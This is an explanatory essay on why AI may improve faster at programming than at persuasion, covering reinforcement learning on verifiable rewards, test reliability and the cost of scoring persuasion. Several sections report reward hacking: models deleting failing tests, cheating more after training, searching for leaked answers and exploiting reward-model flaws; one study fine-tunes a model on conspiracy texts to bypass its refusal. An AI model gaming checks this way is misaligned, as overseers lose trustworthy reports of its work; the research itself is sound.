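# Why AI may improve faster at programming than at persuasion and political strategy

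## How feedback trains a language model, and the argument built on it

Many researchers expect large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to improve faster at programming than at persuasion or political strategy. Political strategy here means choosing and ordering actions over weeks or years to gain support, allies or power among people who respond and compete. The usual reason has to do with how the models are trained. A computer can run a piece of code and check the result in seconds, thousands of times over, but nobody can check that quickly whether an essay changed a voter's mind, let alone whether a coalition will hold until the election. Some people, including the head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, still expect AI to become good at persuasion early.

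### From predicting text to scored attempts

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

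Pretraining produces a model that continues text, which is of limited use on its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a pretrained Llama model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3, which started from the same pretrained Llama, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

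The difference comes from post-training, which is all the later training that shapes how a model answers and acts. It usually combines several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it shifts towards answers that people, or other models standing in for them, prefer in side-by-side comparisons. The scores often come from a reward model trained to predict those preferences. In the newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as a known answer or a program's tests. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of many failed training runs, Verma (2026) describes the three methods as lessons in form, taste and judgement.

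In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is one kind. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. Lambert recalls that the team first planned to call the rewards "ground truth" but changed the term to "verifiable" because a programming problem often has no single true answer to compare against, only a test that many different correct programs can pass.

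Imitation is simpler than scoring a model's attempts, but Guo and colleagues argue that it limits the model to the level of the examples people give it. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise a good answer, not an example of one, so the model can in principle become better than anyone who wrote its training data. But it gives the model less information to learn from. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas an attempt at a programming problem may run to thousands of tokens and receive a single score at the end.

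### One training step on a programming problem

In an example exercise from Lambert's textbook, the model must write a function, fib(n), that returns the nth Fibonacci number (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). Three tests check that fib(0) returns 0, fib(1) returns 1 and fib(10) returns 55. A program scores 1 if it passes all three and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit.

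Suppose we are training a fairly weak model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method used to train DeepSeek-R1. One training step works as follows.

1. The model writes eight programs in response to the same request. They differ because it picks each token with some randomness.
2. A computer runs the tests on all eight. Two pass and six fail.
3. The training software takes the average score, 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around that average, which comes to about 0.43.
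4. Each attempt receives a weight: its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. A pass gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73. A failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58.
5. The software adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of the two passing programs become more probable and those of the six failing programs less probable, in proportion to the weights.

The feedback doesn't identify which line was wrong, so every token in a passing program gets the same +1.73, even in a badly chosen variable name or a pointless comment. Over many problems, the effects of such accidents should roughly cancel, so that training mainly reinforces whatever tends to go with passing. To keep each step small, DeepSeek's version also limits how much a single update can change the probabilities and penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

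Now suppose all eight programs pass. The average is 1, every score minus the average is 0, and no attempt gets any weight. The same happens if all eight fail. The parameters stay where they were and the computing time has bought nothing, because the method learns only from the contrast between better and worse attempts at the same problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, turn this into an exact result. For pass-or-fail scores, the update equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between two averages: the direction that would make the passing attempts more likely, and the direction that would make the failing ones more likely. With k passes among G attempts the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which gives these values for a group of eight:

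| Passes out of 8 | Weight of each pass | Weight of each failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on training, if one occurs. If the model solves a problem half the time, eight attempts will all succeed or all fail less than 1% of the time. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight will contain no success. Bay and Yearick calculate that recovering 95% of the signal available from a very large group would take 11 attempts per group at the 50% success rate and 69 at the 5% rate. They applied their formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight attempts would provide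 no training signal.

Developers reduce this waste by choosing problems of the right difficulty. Lambert reports that many teams keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Either filter would now remove the Fibonacci exercise. *DAPO* also found that the number of problems the model always gets right keeps rising during training. RLVR therefore uses up its useful problems, and developers who want to continue training need a steady supply of harder ones that can be checked reliably.

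Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, make 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step. Over 10,400 steps, this produced about 5.3 million scored attempts. A person who spent one minute marking each attempt would have needed nearly 90,000 hours. Over the run, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

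### The argument in four premises

From here it's a short way to the forecast about programming and persuasion. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Recent gains in what language models can do come largely from reinforcement learning on scored attempts.
2. Programming supplies quick, cheap and accurate scores in abundance.
3. Persuasion and political strategy do not.
4. Gains in programming carry over only partly to persuasion and political strategy.

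Therefore, models improve faster at programming than at persuasion and political strategy.

Several people have made the general case. Guo and colleagues end their report on DeepSeek-R1 by predicting that machines will surpass people at any task a verifier can effectively evaluate, while tasks such as writing, for which a reliable score is hard to construct, may lag. Andriy Burkov, a machine-learning author whom Willison (2025) quoted that April, argued that reinforcement learning works only where someone can attach a reward to the output, which until recently had meant mathematics, logic and code. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed as a "law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and expected a "jagged edge of intelligence" as a result. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, likewise contrasted mathematics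 and code, which progress rapidly, with creative or strategic work, which lags. A 2025 article on the technology news site TechCrunch called this difference the "reinforcement gap".

None of the four researchers' statements is specifically about persuasion. Karpathy's "strategic" tasks are close to political strategy, and the writing that worries Guo and colleagues overlaps with persuasive writing. But the claim that AI will also improve more slowly at persuasion extends their argument and needs its own evidence.

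The claim about where recent gains come from has decent support. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that pretraining drove the scaling from 2018 to 2023, growing by a factor of about a million between OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-4, and that developers then turned to reinforcement learning on already pretrained models. The analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of progress at OpenAI to post-training alone, since by its account the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If that's right, it is close to a natural experiment, because the products improved while pretraining stayed the same, but the account relies on an outside firm's knowledge of OpenAI's internal choices.

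*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's own report on a pair of models, offers a cleaner measurement. Over a reinforcement learning run that cost $2.6 million, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rose steadily from 58.4 to 72.6. The smaller model went from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. These are big gains for the money, but both models could already reach most of their final scores before reinforcement learning began.

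Pretraining's contribution matters for the argument because pretraining does not depend on scores and could improve persuasion as readily as code. Burkov thought in early 2025 that making models bigger had stopped helping unless reinforcement learning followed. SemiAnalysis has since reported that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with better pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that those pretrained on more text also improved faster as reinforcement learning increased. It also estimates that the best share of computing power to use for reinforcement learning rises with the total available, which supports the premise for the largest models. It seems fair to state the premise with "largely", but "entirely" would be wrong.

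The least controversial part of the argument is that programming supplies plenty of scores, though until recently this was less true than people tend to assume. Guo and colleagues wrote that they had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning much to software engineering, as opposed to short competition problems, because evaluating each attempt took too long. As a result, their model improved little over its predecessor on software-engineering benchmarks. This is fairly good evidence for the argument, since it shows that slow feedback held back a skill within programming itself. But the range of skills that can be trained this way can change. By 2026 the MiMo developers were running this sort of training on software engineering across thousands of processors, and scores rose. Money has followed too. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news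 report that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks packaged with a way to score them.

DeepSeek-R1 provides an early, imperfect test of the claims about tasks other than programming, because Guo and colleagues measured the model after each stage of its training. The stage devoted to reasoning problems raised its mathematics competition score from 59.0 to 74.0 and its programming contest rating from 1534 to 1687. On two benchmarks based on a judge's preferences between answers to open-ended requests, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if gains from training on reasoning problems carried over only partly to other tasks.

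But a later stage of training included 400 steps with scores from reward models, and over that stage results on the same two preference benchmarks rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and from 75.6 to 92.3. So a learned score can quickly improve a skill that no automatic check covers. Guo and colleagues stopped at 400 steps because longer training of this kind risked teaching the model to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers. The argument depends heavily on whether that limit is a temporary engineering problem or a lasting one. Pleasing a judge who compares two answers is also quite different from changing the mind of someone who disagrees.

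### Altman's opposite forecast

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on social media that he expected AI to outdo humans at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He gave no reason for the forecast. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023) reported it for Fox News the following week in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. According to the programme notes for Altman's October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover.

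Both forecasts could come true in principle. The four-premise argument is about how fast AI improves, while Altman's remark is about the order in which AI passes human performance, and he compared persuasion with general intelligence, not with programming. AI might improve slowly at persuasion and still surpass humans early if the best human persuaders are not much better than a model is after pretraining. Human persuaders have limited time, tire of arguing, and know only so many facts.

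The argument and Altman's forecast conflict over how a model could surpass the best humans at persuasion. If imitation can't take a model beyond the level of the people it imitates, as Guo and colleagues hold, and if persuasion has no usable score and gains little from training on code, then it is not obvious how a model could become superhuman at persuasion. Altman's forecast can be right only if at least one of those conditions is false. Perhaps someone can build a good enough score for persuasion, or training on code improves persuasion more than the argument assumes. A model that has absorbed the arguments of millions of writers, and can produce the relevant one on demand, may also already be more persuasive than any one of them without further training.

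## What makes a task verifiable, from program tests to election campaigns

A score for persuasion would have to meet certain requirements before a model could learn much from it. Wei and Karpathy each listed such requirements in 2025. Their main examples were mathematics, code and puzzles, but we can also apply the requirements to a conversation with a voter or a whole election campaign.

### Wei's five conditions and Karpathy's three

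In July 2025 Wei listed five properties that make it easy to train AI on a task:

1. Objective truth. Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. Low noise. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward. The check can rank several solutions to one problem from better to worse, instead of only separating right from wrong.

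According to the "verifier's law" built on this list, AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify, and it will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The law doesn't rule out progress on tasks that are hard to verify. Wei reasons that quick, accurate checks let a developer make many training updates, each carrying a lot of information.

Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would have trouble becoming popular. If so, we have few measurements of hard-to-verify skills, and we can't tell from the solved benchmarks whether those skills lag.

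Karpathy's list, from November 2025, describes the environment in which a model practises. The environment has to be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that some automatic process can score each one. Where a task lacks these properties, a model can improve only through imitation or whatever carries over from other training.

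Resettability, which Wei's list omits, matters a great deal for persuasion. The training step for the Fibonacci exercise compared eight attempts at the same problem. Nobody can make eight attempts to persuade the same person from the same starting point, because after the first attempt the person has already heard the arguments. A developer would need eight different people, which would make it hard to tell whether different results came from the attempts or from the people.

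Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code, and the amount of time people spend watching videos. Watch time is a human reaction, but it is verifiable because video platforms automatically log what every viewer does. Persuasion can therefore be verified when the intended reaction is easy to record, even though it happens in people's heads, but a changed vote is much harder to record than a click.

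### Easy to check, or only easier to check than to do

Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do, which he calls the asymmetry of verification. A Sudoku, for example, takes a while to solve but only moments to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some ideas take far longer to check than to propose. A person can describe a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy for most people takes years.

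For training, the time and effort a check takes matter more than the asymmetry between doing a task and checking it. A computer adds 900-digit numbers almost instantly, so it could score millions of attempts at such sums, even though checking them is no easier than doing them. Winning an election takes thousands of people and a lot of money, while anyone can look up who won. That enormous asymmetry is nearly useless for training because the result arrives only once every few years.

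Verifiability also depends on whether someone has prepared a way to check the answer. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim points out that no program can mark a proposed answer to a competition mathematics problem without the answer key, which Kim calls privileged information. Tests serve the same purpose for code. A task may therefore be verifiable in principle but not yet in practice, because nobody has written the key or tests.

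Once someone has created an answer key or a set of tests, it can be used to score any number of attempts. But each new attempt to persuade takes more of a human listener's time, unless a model can stand in for the listener.

### Five tasks graded

The grades below are rough judgements against Wei's five conditions and Karpathy's requirement that the task be resettable.

| Task | Agreed standard | Speed of check | Checks in bulk | Noise | Graded score | Resettable |
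|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A function with tests | Mostly | Seconds | Yes | Low, but tests miss errors | Share of tests passed | Yes |
| Maintainable code | Partly | Minutes by rubric, months in use | Yes, after costly preparation | Moderate | Yes, with a rubric | Yes |
| One persuasive conversation | Yes, if the aim is a stated attitude | About a quarter of an hour | As many as there are paid listeners | High | 0 to 100 scale | Only with a new person |
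| A negotiation | Partly | Minutes to months | Staged ones only | High | Where the terms have a price | Staged ones only |
| An election campaign | On who won, not on why | Months or years | No | Very high | Vote share | No |

The largest drop in verifiability in the table is between a single persuasive conversation and a campaign. The conversation is closer to a programming exercise than to an election in how easily the result can be checked.

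### How far program tests can be trusted

A set of tests checks a limited number of inputs. A program that returned 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and nonsense for everything else, would pass all three tests for the Fibonacci function. Real tests are more thorough, but an incorrect program can still pass them.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source software projects. For each one, a model must write a patch (a change to the code) that passes hidden tests. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote a formal specification for each issue, a mathematically exact statement of what the corrected code must do for every permitted input. For an issue in which a plotting library cut off part of a histogram, the specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's boundaries and each boundary to touch the outermost point. Using these specifications,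 Ma and colleagues found that about a quarter of the patches from Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test still gave a wrong result for some input.

The model resolved 95.1% of the issues when given a correct specification, compared with 85.0% without one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the others usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour. So even a mathematical proof that code is correct depends on someone having accurately stated what the code should do.

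Sometimes people cannot tell whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an audit of 877 patches that had passed their tests. Running the rest of the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. A search for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the human-written fix flagged 260. People examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Many of the differences between patch and fix involve behaviour that the original bug report never mentioned, so the objective truth that the first condition requires may not exist.

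Tests also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that 59.4% of 138 audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. The audit covered only problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, so the rate for all 500 problems would be lower. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never gave, while others accept incomplete fixes.

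A flawed test may never cause problems for the programmer who wrote it. Flaws matter more in reinforcement learning, because training also reinforces behaviour that exploits them. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures it by altering programming tasks so that the tests contradict the instructions. A model can then pass only by taking a shortcut, such as deleting the failing test.

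*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that training can make models cheat more. The researchers fine-tuned small models on examples, then trained them with reinforcement learning in a setting where cheating was possible, and measured how often they cheated on a different set of programming problems. In one model specialised for code, the cheating rate rose from 4% to 41% over the two stages. In another, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning.

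Much larger models do it as well. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with the network blocked and later versions of the code removed. Nearly every model still searched for the finished answer, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui believes they learned this in training environments that had leaked the answers. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, but the explanation does fit the *Countdown-Code* result. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports similar behaviour in cybersecurity tasks. Every model it checked tried to cheat some of the time, and the more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than the others.

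### Code that other people have to live with

Code can pass its tests and give correct results but still be hard for the next programmer to change. The evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, after an adjustment for inconsistency among the reviewers. The adjustment was large because the maintainers approved only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, when they reviewed them without being told who wrote them.

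METR also found that the share of patches that maintainers would accept grew 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, as we would expect if models improve fastest at whatever a computer can score. The evidence is weak, because the standard error was 5.5 points and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best available at their release.

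Maintainability is hard to score because its effects appear late. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found a way to measure it sooner. They took pairs of programs that passed the same tests, one written by a person and one by an AI agent, and gave an agent a further task that built on each. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the agent succeeded less often when building on AI-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Small choices about how to handle errors and unexpected inputs explained more of the difference than standard measures of code complexity, which explained little of it.

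The measurement gets harder over longer periods. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) argues that coding agents should be judged by the burden their code places on a project over time. But *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) concludes that findings about how well AI-written code lasts depend on how researchers choose to measure it.

The company Cognition has tried to make this kind of quality checkable now. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks for which maintainers wrote down what they would accept and reject. In one task, a model has to send every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The maintainer's criteria rule out this solution. The output is identical, but if anyone later changed where the function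 sends its text, the warning would be split between two places.

Each of the 150 tasks took over 40 hours of a maintainer's time, or more than 6,000 hours in total. The task writers also tried to beat their own criteria with deliberately lazy solutions. In June 2026 Opus 4.8 had the best score, 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. Cognition has since revised the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that one revision gives a zero to any run that consulted sources containing the solution, so even a carefully built check needed protection against shortcuts.

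Models still improved quickly. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. About 30% of the tasks are broken, so it is hard to know exactly what that rise means, but faulty tests probably don't explain all of it. Fast progress apparently doesn't require a perfect check. This is weak evidence that AI could also improve quickly at persuasion, where no check will be perfect either.

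### From one conversation to a campaign

Researchers can score a persuasive conversation fairly well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings, which is available within minutes and doesn't require anyone to judge the quality of the arguments.

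An immediate rating is a narrow measure of persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A developer who trained a model on the immediate rating would reward a change that mostly fades. Training on the lasting effect would mean waiting most of a year for each round of feedback.

A negotiation can be easier or harder to score than a conversation, depending on whether it is staged. When two parties haggle over a price in a staged exercise, the organiser can privately tell each of them the worst price to accept, score the agreed price against those limits, and repeat the exercise with a new pair. In a real negotiation, neither side knows the other's limit, so neither can tell how much better a price it could have got. A hard bargain may also cost more later if the other side refuses to deal again.

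An election campaign meets almost none of the conditions that make a task verifiable. The vote is a clear final score, but it comes after months of decisions and doesn't show which of them helped. A single score for a program has the same drawback, but a model can make thousands of attempts at programming. A party may get one attempt in five years, with different candidates, a different economy and voters who remember the last campaign.

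Records of past elections are of limited help in judging a model's campaign strategies. A set of tests can score any program the model writes, but an election record only shows the result of the strategies the campaigns actually followed. If a model proposes that the losing party should have spent its last month on housing instead of crime, the record can't show whether that would have worked.

Campaigns also have opponents, so a message that worked on Monday may fail on Tuesday because the other side has found an answer to it, whereas a function that passed its tests will pass them again. Hackenburg and colleagues add that messages tend to differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A campaign with weaker arguments can therefore win by reaching a bigger audience, and a model that learned only from the result could learn the wrong lesson about which arguments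 persuade people.

Campaigns include some smaller tasks with measurable results, such as choosing which of two fundraising letters will bring in more money. A model could get good at such tasks and still be poor at political strategy, which involves deciding what to fight over, when, and with which allies.

### Practice with people

According to an argument posted online in 2026, the difficulty is that models get almost no practice dealing directly with people during training. They learn about people from text or from reward models built on human preferences. This may teach a model to predict what people will do, or what they believe and want, but it doesn't teach the model how to intervene in a social situation and change the outcome.

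A model can predict the results of a campaign's usual actions without being able to predict what would happen if the campaign acted differently. Suppose a party sends its canvassers mainly to streets where it already has support. A model trained on their reports will correctly predict that visits go well, but the reports contain little evidence about visits to people who dislike the party. To get that evidence, the party has to canvass some of those people, preferably chosen at random.

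On this argument, a developer who wanted a persuasive model would have to hire large numbers of people for it to practise on, or find a substitute that works at scale, such as having it persuade other AI systems. The argument relies on a guess that good data from people would be extremely expensive and good substitutes scarce. If that is right, even very advanced models might have rather poor social skills.

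It allows for two exceptions. Greater general intelligence might bring good social skills without much practice, or a model might become extremely persuasive without them, for example because it can draw on more information than the person it is talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues provide some support for the second possibility, since they traced most of AI's advantage over expert humans to the amount of information it delivered.

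The claim about practice is also less true after a model's release than during its training. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. In some of those conversations people presumably change their minds and say so. The logs would be a large but messy source of feedback, because users choose what to talk about, few of them rate their opinions before and after, and there is no control group.

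### What it costs to find out which version persuades better

We can check the guess about expense with some arithmetic. The example is illustrative. Suppose a developer has two versions of a model and wants to know whether one is more persuasive by 1 point on the 0 to 100 scale. Suppose also that individual results have a standard deviation of 20 points, because people differ in how they react. The developer accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula for the number of conversations per version is

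n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The first part comes to about 15.7, and (20 ÷ 1)² is 400. Multiplied together, they give about 6,300 conversations for each version.

The treatment conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' first study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the ordinary people they hired as persuaders earned £12 an hour. At the same rate for the people being persuaded, a conversation would cost £2.80 and each version about £17,500, before recruitment fees. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports similar actual payments of $2.50 for a text conversation of about nine minutes and $3.75 for a spoken one of about twelve.

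Testing 6,300 short programs, at 2 seconds each, would take one processor core three and a half hours. At an assumed rental price of 5p an hour per core, that costs about 18p, roughly a hundred thousand times less than the conversations. The gap is smaller for large software projects. If each of the 6,300 test runs occupied four cores for ten minutes, the total would be about £210, still some 80 times less than the conversations.

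Detecting small differences in programming ability also takes a large sample. To distinguish a model version that passes 51% of the time from one that passes 50%, you would need about 39,000 programs per version, if each version worked on its own random selection of problems. That is more than the 6,300 conversations, but short programs would still cost only about £1 per version.

The number of conversations needed grows with the inverse square of the difference being measured. Detecting a 5-point improvement would take about 250 conversations per version and cost £700, while detecting a half-point improvement would take 25,000 per version. The cost of testing therefore rises quickly as early gains in persuasion give way to smaller refinements. If the developer wants to measure the lasting effect, and only a seventh of a 1-point advantage survives, the test needs 49 times as many conversations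 as a test of the immediate effect, or over 300,000 per version, and the developer has to wait several months for the result.

A British general election has too few constituencies to reliably detect a small difference between two campaign strategies. If a party assigned one of the strategies at random to each constituency, and unrelated local causes moved results by a standard deviation of 5 points, the sample-size formula shows that detecting a 1-point difference would take about 390 constituencies per strategy. That is 780 in total, and the country has only 650. The party would also have to run both strategies at once without voters in one place hearing about the strategy used in another.

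People who persuade for a living face the same noise. Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 elite debaters and showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written instead. After eight hours of this coaching, the debaters were 1.0 point more persuasive, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. With a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 20 conversations could easily be off by 9 points in either direction, so a debater would have trouble telling good technique from luck. Poor feedback may hold people back as much as it does machines, so Altman's forecast that AI will become superhuman at persuasion early could still be right.

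### Noise raises the price of learning

Reinforcement learning can use scores that are individually unreliable, so a developer doesn't have to establish that one version is better before each training update. Suppose one approach is 5 points more persuasive than another, with the same standard deviation of 20, and the model tries each on one person. The better approach gets the higher score about 57% of the time. If the model tries each on 100 people, the better approach has the higher average about 96% of the time. Training does something similar across its updates, as random errors in opposite directions offset each other. Learning from noisy scores is therefore possible, but it takes more trials.

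"Extremely expensive" seems right for a university but doubtful for a leading AI company. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run used about 5.3 million scored attempts. At £2.80 each, that many conversations would cost about £15 million, a small part of the $1 billion a year that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on reinforcement learning environments. But they would take 1.2 million hours of people's time, and a model would learn less from them than from the same number of mathematics problems because each score would carry less information.

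Averaging doesn't remove errors that always point in the same direction. If a test suite doesn't check for a bug, it passes programs with that bug every time, and more training makes those programs more likely. Persuasion scores have such errors too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasive effect as accurate ones, and that the people being persuaded mostly couldn't tell them apart. Training a model only to raise its persuasion score would therefore do little to reward accuracy.

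## What can replace an automatic check

Paying people for millions of conversations is expensive, so developers look for a cheaper score to use in place of a listener's reaction. They have tried reward models trained on human preferences, checklists applied by another model, simulated listeners, games between models, and the reactions of real users. All of these have systematic errors, which models tend to learn to exploit during training. Depending on the errors, a model might still learn from such a score how to persuade people.

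### Reward models copy opinions, not changes of mind

A preference reward model turns a limited number of human judgements into an unlimited supply of scores. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer then trains a model to give every answer a number, adjusting it until the answers people picked tend to get the higher numbers. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

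1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. The finished reward model can score a new answer in a fraction of a second, and reinforcement learning then works as it did for the Fibonacci exercise, with the reward model in place of the tests.

The reward model learns whatever separates the preferred answers from the others, whether or not it relates to quality. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that such models tend to pick up on length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people who compared the answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which training against a learned reward model eventually lowered the score from a second reward model that the researchers treated as the true standard. DeepSeek's developers stopped after 400 steps because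 of this danger.

People's opinion of a persuasive message is also a poor guide to its effect on them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments that varied the emotional language and apparent personality of a chatbot asking for charitable donations. The changes affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on whether people gave. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some participants learned how language models work by playing the part of one in training, then met AI agents that tried to persuade them. Their odds of being persuaded were about 42% lower than a control group's, yet in one scenario, about a hotel, they rated the agent as more persuasive than the control group did (5.23 on average, against 4.44). This compares groups of people rather than messages, but it shows that ratings and effects can move in opposite directions.

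A developer can avoid this problem by building the comparisons from measured changes in attitude. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tried this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They first fine-tuned the model on conspiracy texts, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively, and then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, where one had shifted its reader's attitude by over two points more than the other.

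They then had 835 people read texts on ten American political issues. The average change in attitude was 0.056 for a neutral text and 0.103 for the model trained only on conspiracy texts. Imitating persuasive arguments raised the model's figure to 0.178. Training on pairs then brought it to 0.185, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But the pairs came from the same data that the model had already imitated, and each compared two different readers' reactions, so the "winning" argument may have had the more persuadable reader. A study of 76,977 people, which Dalmiere and colleagues summarise, did find gains from post-training with a learned judge, so weak data seems a likelier explanation for the missing gain than a flaw in the method.

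### Checklists applied by another model

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer. A second model, the judge, reads each attempt and decides which criteria it meets. Gunjal and colleagues had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer, and gave each criterion a weight of 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional, and 0.9 if it was about avoiding a common mistake. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

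A rubric for a letter urging a town council to build a cycle lane might give points for stating the cost correctly (1.0), answering the objection about lost parking (0.7), mentioning a local street (0.3) and avoiding invented figures (0.9), for a total of 2.9. A letter that does everything except answer the parking objection scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. A program's tests are a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion that a computer can check exactly.

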